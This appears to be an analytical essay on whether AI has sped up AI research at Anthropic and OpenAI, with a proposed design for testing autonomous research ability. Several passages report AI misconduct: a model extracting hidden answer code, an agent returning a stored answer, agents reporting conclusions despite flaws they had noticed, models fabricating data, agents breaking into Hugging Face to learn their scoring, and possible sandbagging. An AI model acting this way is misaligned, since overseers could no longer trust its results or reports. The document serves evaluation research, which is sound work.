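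Hiring raises the same difficulty, because if it had sped up too, the extra staff would account for some of the acceleration. METR saw the headcount data, and Cotra assumes that the human workforce has kept growing at roughly its old rate.

A more serious rival explanation, from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic's acceleration may have come from a change in training that OpenAI had made earlier. Epoch AI found that the best score in the industry began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length. nostalgebraist points out that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, by about the same factor. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration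 in 2024, because agents were not yet good enough.

This explanation fits the public data about as well as METR's does. METR saw confidential data on reinforcement learning that may count against this explanation, but readers cannot check that data. The next year should help separate the two explanations, because the slope should stay steady from now on if the cause was a late change in training and keep getting steeper if the cause is growing help from AI.

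### Whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold

METR published a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report on the same day. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of Anthropic's report was less definite than the public verdict that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress. Its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because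 no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the public wording presented an uncertain estimate as a clear negative.

Cotra's stronger reading is that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. It relies on two of the threshold's conditions, that progress is twice as fast as the best pace from before AI contributed much and that AI is a plausible cause. METR's central estimates roughly meet both. But the policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and METR's figures suggest it is about 1.6 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, the total pace would have to be about 2.7 times the earlier one to meet this condition. That is near the top of METR's interval, so Cotra's reading is possible but far from established.

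A few days after METR's assessment, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on expected progress. METR's findings do make that decision reasonable, because Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the assessment.

### Eight times as much code

If AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, its researchers should be getting much more done. Between April and June 2026, they merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines of code rather than their value.

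Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much more productive researchers become when they produce eight times as much code. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that the rest of their work has not sped up, and that output is proportional to code^0.5 × other work^0.5. Under these assumptions, a researcher becomes √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

If half the work stayed the same, the bottleneck formula would limit the gain to a factor of two. Kwa argues that such a strict limit is unlikely because researchers wrote eight times as much code. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they would have had no use for more than twice as much. The extra code suggests that code can replace some of the other work, for example when a team runs many experiments to avoid a long discussion about which one to run.

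Or much of the extra code may be worth very little. Kwa describes colleagues at METR using AI to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check, or to build a program that maps how a project's tasks depend on each other. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4, and lowers Kwa's estimate of the gain to around two. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5.

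If researchers become 2.8 times as productive, AI progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.8, using the same exponent of 0.55 for labor, because experiments still need chips. Doubling the pace would require researchers to be 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more cautious, estimating that working four times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75.

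Cotra works backward from a doubled pace of progress to how much faster people must be working. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace turns a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. If training compute still triples, as in a normal year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three times their usual rate. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of two to three. If labor and research compute matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find, Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress the necessary labor speedup is perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

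Cotra's figure of ten for the autumn is four times Kwa's 2.5 for the spring. Models improved in between, and Kwa counted only the help with code, but a fourfold rise within half a year would be remarkable. More chips for experiments would help to explain the gap, since a company that expands its research compute can double its pace with a much smaller gain in labor. The staff's figure of 12 is weak evidence, because programmers in METR's trial judged their own speed so badly.

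### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and at 50% the loss is 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. In the first case it is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens, and in the second it is 2.

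In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the data would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had cited much the same concern about competitors to explain the redactions.

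*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling 14% a year. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown.

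In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests an explanation for the timing that does not involve AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explanation is right, the slow period was unusually slow and the fast one includes work from earlier years, so a ratio of the two greatly exaggerates any lasting change. gw does not claim to know that it is right, but considers it the default unless someone finds a better explanation. It fits the date of the break well.

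Loss also misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. The reverse can also happen. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke its trend, but the Epoch index and METR's own capability index did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model that predicts text better may gain less from thinking for longer.

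Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limits on AI development, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. He also writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have typically overestimated the figure.

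This supports METR's conclusion that training compute did not drive Anthropic's acceleration. It also slightly weakens Cotra's calculation. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds of the growth instead of half, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast, rather than three times, to double the overall pace. But Kaplan's account does not show whether people or AI found the better algorithms. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is a reason to take Tadepalli's objection seriously.

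### Whether the steps are equal

An acceleration factor is a ratio of slopes, so it makes sense only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. The capability index's formula makes each step of a given size multiply a model's odds of success on a benchmark by the same amount. If one step takes a model from 50% to 80%, which multiplies its odds by four, the next takes it from 80% to 94%. The scores don't show that the two steps took equal research effort or make an equal difference to what the model can do.

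Anthropic's threshold measures progress by the extra computing power that would have produced it, and converting index points into that unit can change the acceleration factor. Suppose a tenfold increase in effective computing power used to add 10 points but now adds 15, because companies have learned to train models for the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks. A company that goes from 15 points a year to 29 has gone from 1.5 tenfold increases a year to 1.9. Its acceleration factor is therefore 1.3, although dividing 29 points by 15 would give 1.9.

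Saturation makes the top of the scale less reliable. Going from 98% to 99% on a benchmark roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, just as going from 50% to 67% does, but a few badly written questions could hide or create the one-point change. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

Different scales do give different factors. The changes in 2024 appeared both in the Epoch index and in METR's time horizons, but with different dates and sizes:

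| Measure | Change in slope | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in the industry on the Epoch index | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| METR time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | October 2025 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 |

The choice of curve also matters. When Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated, it tried several curves, including a straight line, a line with a break, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and an exponential. A break that appears on several scales and with several kinds of curve is much less likely to be a product of the units. The agreement on a break in 2024 is therefore good evidence that something changed, though only weak evidence that the pace almost doubled.

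### Faster research without an autonomous researcher

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The pace of progress could still have doubled, because AI can speed up work that people direct. The slope would look the same if agents were completing a few important projects from start to finish, and METR publishes no figures for separate stages of the work that would distinguish these two cases.

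If a company doubles the speed of its research, it makes as much progress during a three-month safety test as it used to make in six months. Dangers like this depend on the pace of progress, no matter who chooses the research questions, so a reliable measurement of the pace would be more useful here than proof that a model can work alone.

The measurement is much less useful as a test of any particular model. A new model might be able to carry out whole projects months before its work affects the scores of later models, and a shortage of chips could delay the effect further. The measurement also doesn't indicate what outsiders could do. Anthropic's pace depends on its researchers, private data and chips as well as on Claude, so a doubling of that pace is little evidence of how much the same model would help a small group trying to develop a virus.

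## How to test the whole research loop

Testing whether a model can do research by itself requires giving it whole research projects and checking the results. No existing test does this well enough to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, but a better one could combine the strongest parts of several.

### Choosing the discoveries

A team testing whether a new model can invent useful methods for training AI needs several held-out discoveries, because a capable model could fail on a single one through bad luck. Ten discoveries from different areas of machine learning would be a reasonable start.

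The team should draw the discoveries for the test at random from a list of all that qualify, before any model has tried them. Otherwise it might unintentionally pick discoveries that are unusually easy or hard for the model. To qualify, a discovery must improve results by much more than the normal difference between two runs of the same program. The team should rerun the original code to confirm this, since a published gain can be due to luck. As in InnovationEval, any new method that performs as well as the original discovery counts as a success.

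Unpublished discoveries are the safest choice, because nobody can look them up and no model has trained on them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's main question, six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and GPU time. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as if for the conference. They scored one attempt 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

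### Checking for contamination

A discovery published after the model's stated training cutoff may still be in its training data, because researchers give talks, share drafts and post code months before a paper appears. An older paper may contain the same method, just as some supposedly open Erdős problems turned out to have published solutions. The team should search for earlier versions and ask the model about the topic to see whether it supplies details it could not have worked out. If it does, the team should not test that model on that discovery. Anyone who sends an unpublished idea to a company's model needs the company's agreement not to train on it.

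Whether to allow internet access is a harder choice. An agent with access could look up a published discovery, but an agent without it is at a disadvantage because real researchers read the literature constantly. Giving the agent only literature from before the discovery would solve most of the problem. Kirgis and colleagues allowed full access because there was no answer online.

### Setting the budget and the human baseline

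The budget should be large enough for good researchers to make the discovery. Papers usually report only the cost of the final experiments, so the team should ask the discoverers what they spent in total, including on ideas that failed. The team should also record how the agent's results improve as it spends more. If they are still improving when the budget runs out, the team can conclude little from a failure about what the agent could do with a larger budget.

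Agents can also budget poorly. The Opus 4.8 agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the full amount in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Better software around the model might fix this, so testers should try that before counting such a failure against the model.

A human baseline shows how hard the task is. Several groups of specialists should get the same question, starting code and computing budget as the agent, and the agent has to match their success rate. The specialists must not know the discovery either, so they have to finish their work before it becomes public. If none of five groups succeeds, an agent's failure doesn't show that it is worse than people. People need weeks where an agent needs days, so the test should report their working times separately.

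### Registering each hypothesis

Before each experiment, the agent registers its hypothesis, the number of runs it plans, how it will measure the outcome, and what result would count against the hypothesis. A separate program stores the entry, which the agent cannot change. As *Reproducibility* (2025) explains, registration lets reviewers tell a prediction from an after-the-fact explanation.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) concerns studies in which AI agents are the subjects, but its main argument applies equally when agents are the researchers. Extra runs cost almost nothing, so little discourages anyone from trying variations until one works.

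The agent can still explore, but it has to label those runs as exploratory and cannot use them as evidence for its final claim. The team compares the register with the computer's log of every run. This comparison would have exposed the repeated training runs in InnovationEval without anyone reading the transcripts.

Testers should register their own plan too. METR's (2026) time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If testers settled in their plan how to score such attempts, they would not be choosing after they saw the results.

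*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter version to reduce p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. Researchers settle their procedure using current models, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. In the paper's experiments, four of the six later models would still have produced a misleading result under at least one choice of settings. The protection therefore came from committing to a procedure in advance, not from newer models being harder to manipulate.

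### Rerunning the final claim

Suppose an agent's method is useless, but its score varies from run to run along a bell curve. The agent runs it 20 times and reports the best score. The chance that all 20 scores fall below a level z, measured in standard deviations above the mean, is

Φ(z)^20

where Φ(z) is the chance that a single score does. On average, this puts the best score about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. If the existing method solves 40% of a set of problems and the standard deviation is one percentage point, the useless method will seem to solve about 42%. A single run of it would pass a conventional 5% significance test one time in 20, but the best of 20 runs would pass 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20).

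To remove the luck, somebody else should rerun the final program with new random seeds and data that the agent has never used. The useless method then drops back to about 40%. The number of reruns a team can do depends on how long each one takes. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post about a contest to train a small image classifier quickly, gives scores based on 200 runs of each solution. If a method needs days of training on many chips, the team may manage only three or four runs, which can confirm only large gains.

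New data can also expose a program that has the answer stored in it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to search for the best way to protect a quantum computer from errors. Its program returned a stored answer, and would run a real search only if someone changed a setting that the scorer never touched. A new version of the problem would probably have made the stored answer wrong.

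### Judging novelty without knowing the author

Specialists should judge whether a method is new without knowing who or what produced it. An editor first rewrites every method in the same plain format, because an agent's prose can identify it. The judges then receive the agent's methods mixed with those of the human groups and a few reworded old methods, and they need several days to search the literature. If they fail to spot the old methods, their judgments of the others are not very reliable. At the end they guess the author of each method, and if they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

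Kirgis and colleagues deliberately did not blind the evaluation. The original researchers had spent months on the same questions and could judge the agents' answers in detail, but they also knew that an AI had done the work and might have preferred their own approach. This probably made no difference because the agents' papers were so weak, but it could with a stronger paper. The original researchers should therefore judge how well the agent answered the question, and outsiders should judge novelty.

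### Finding where a failure happened

A project can fail at any stage, and the final result alone does not show which. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes scoring individual decisions, such as what to do next or when to stop. But it is hard to know which decision was right. The paper uses fixed rules to set the correct answers for its 2,000 test cases. When a separate AI model answered 60 cases from an earlier version without seeing those answers, its answers matched on only 15.

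A more reliable method is to repeat the project with some of the work already done:

| What people supply | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|
| The goal | Everything |
| The goal and the idea | Write the code, run the experiments, interpret and validate the results |
| The goal, the idea and working code | Choose and run the experiments, interpret and validate the results |
| Finished results, some of them misleading | Work out what they show and what to do next |

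If an agent fails when given only the goal but succeeds when also given the idea, the obstacle was coming up with the idea. If it still fails when given working code, the problem is how it plans or interprets experiments.

Judges can also score each stage from the agent's files. Fei and colleagues did this for 800 runs on 100 tasks, using six stages and 45 kinds of failure. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent noticed a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and reported its conclusion anyway. A final score would not have shown that the agent had noticed the flaw. An AI judge did most of this scoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with human experts was 0.75 when it could inspect the code, logs and data, compared with 0.53 for a model that read only the transcript, and only once.

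In the logs that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the agents also seemed to struggle mainly with testing their ideas. They began with ideas much like those behind the papers and managed all the engineering, but they dropped their best ideas after small, weak experiments. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours.

### A task with nothing to find

At least one project should be a null task, in which no improvement is possible. For example, the team could make 20% of the test answers wrong at random, as Luo and colleagues did, and start the agent with a method that already reaches the resulting limit of about 80%. An honest agent would then report that nothing worked. As *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out, an agent that reports success on an impossible task must have taken a shortcut.

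*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 tasks in which the only correct response was to admit failure. When data were missing, all seven made some up, differing only in whether they disclosed it. Removing the pressure to finish from the instructions cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, although the models made up data just as often. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly found that adding one sentence that gave the agent a way to report a failure made dishonest answers about a tenth as common.

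Because the wording matters, the team should use two versions of the null task, one that invites the agent to report finding nothing and one that presses for a result, as busy employees often will. The agent needs a permitted way to stop in both versions. Kirgis and colleagues required a paper, and acknowledge that this requirement may be why one of their agents wrote up a negative result. The null task must also look like the other projects. Its result means little without theirs, because an agent that always reported failure would pass the null task.

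### What ten failures rule out

Suppose the model fails on all ten discoveries. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten failures in ten attempts are still compatible with a success rate of about 26%, which would be remarkable for a researcher. A company that gave such a model 1,000 similar projects a year could expect about 260 discoveries.

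| Discoveries attempted, all without success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The calculation assumes that the discoveries are independent. Running each one three times helps to show whether a failure was bad luck, but does not turn ten discoveries into 30 independent ones.

Even this bound applies only to the model as the team tested it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, trial runs without extended reasoning produced much worse papers than the main runs. A software fault also reset one of the main runs 14 times, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. The developer's engineers will have months to find better tools and instructions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, suggested in 2025 that outsiders could earn bounties for beating the scores that companies report, which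 would be a good check on weak elicitation.

A model might also underperform deliberately, for example if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Reading its reasoning can help detect this. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming deliberately. Further training can also bring out a hidden ability, and Open Philanthropy cites an experiment in which this worked on models whose abilities researchers had locked behind a password. But such training usually needs examples of good performance, which are scarce for original research.

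A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real work. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because hiding it from capable models is increasingly difficult. Disclosure is reasonable for a test of ability, but it makes good behavior on a null task less reassuring. METR found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation was scored, so testers cannot assume a test's integrity will hold.

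None of this weakens a success in the same way. If a model makes a valid new discovery, and the team has ruled out contamination and cheating, then the model is evidently capable of making one.

### Costs and objections

Few discoveries qualify, because each must be recent, measurable and affordable to test. Its discoverers must also be willing to share it before they publish, because new models will learn it once it is public.

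The design also needs a lot of expert time. Kirgis's team reports in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that it spent more than 100 hours analyzing logs for a study of only two research questions. At that rate, ten discoveries would take more than 500 hours. The human baseline would take much longer. If five pairs of specialists spent a month on each of the ten discoveries, they would need more than eight person-years in total, so the baseline might have to be limited to two or three discoveries.

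A more basic objection is that rediscovery is easier than discovery, because somebody has already picked a question that has a good answer. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) avoided this by using open problems. Ten scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and listed the conditions a successful one would have to meet. Nine agents attempted every problem, producing 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed a separate honesty check, which covered, for example, whether the numbers in a paper matched the logs.

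This is closer to real research, especially as about half of the problems offer no single number to improve. But nobody yet knows whether the problems can be solved to the scientists' standard, and a paper failed if it missed even one condition. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the agents tested and passed the honesty check most often, on 11 of the 15 problems. The 135 failures are not independent, because all the agents worked on the same 15 problems. For each agent, 15 failures in 15 attempts put an upper bound of 18% on its success rate. It would still be worth adding a few open problems to the held-out discoveries, because an agent could not solve one by rediscovering a known result.

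Timing may be the hardest problem. A week of experiments, a week of reruns and two or three weeks of judging take four or five weeks in total, and the company's staff could be using the model throughout. As with InnovationEval, newer models may also be released before the results are.

### Measuring continuously instead

A company could instead keep a record of all its research projects and have outsiders examine a random sample every month. They would note for each project who chose the question, who designed the experiments, how often people stepped in, and whether the result still held up six months later. Because the work is real, the model has no test to recognize and nobody has to find held-out discoveries. The tasks get harder as the company's research does, which makes saturation less likely. The company could assign some projects at random to an older model for comparison. METR's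 progress report describes its randomized trial of programmers as a promising method for early warning of AI R&D automation.

The record of human help matters most, because without it a closely supervised success looks like an autonomous one. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) found that almost every published open-ended evaluation lacked at least one essential element, such as documented human interventions, public logs or results that report cost and capability together.

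Outsiders can also track how quickly discoveries appear. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports a sharp acceleration in finding software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics, and no dramatic change in finding optimizations. But it covers only public discoveries, and AI companies may have others they haven't published.

Continuous measurement is seriously limited because it covers only what people ask AI to do. If employees never give a model a whole project, their records cannot show that it could have completed one. The records also contain nothing about a model that nobody has used yet. A sensible compromise would be to measure continuously and run the whole-project test a few times a year and whenever the records change sharply.

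### From a result to a decision

Before the test, the company should write down how it will respond to each possible result. It also needs a warning level below the danger level. The danger level is the ability at which strong safeguards must already be working, so the warning has to come early enough for the company to build them. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds follow this principle.

The gap between the warning level and the danger level depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the success rate doubles every four months, new security takes six months to build, and the test takes two. The rate could double twice in those eight months, so the warning level should be no higher than a quarter of the danger level. If the danger level is a 20% success rate, the warning level should be at most 5%.

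Ten discoveries are too few to measure such low success rates. Even if a model fails on all ten, the upper bound on its success rate is still above the danger level, and ruling out a rate of 20% would take 14 straight failures. The company could treat a single confirmed success as a warning. A model with a 20% success rate would trigger that warning 89% of the time, but a model with a 5% rate would trigger it only 40% of the time. The company therefore also has to base the warning on easier achievements, such as succeeding when people supply the idea, or reaching half of a discovery's gain. Models should manage these more often, so ten discoveries would give more information about how often they do.

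A model that shows none of these signs passes for now, and the company repeats the test when its models or tools improve substantially. If the signs appear, the company starts building safeguards and tests more discoveries. If the model makes several confirmed discoveries, the company acts as if the model has reached the danger level until further tests show otherwise. If cheating spoils a test, the company should treat that as a warning too, because otherwise a model could avoid closer scrutiny by spoiling its own test.
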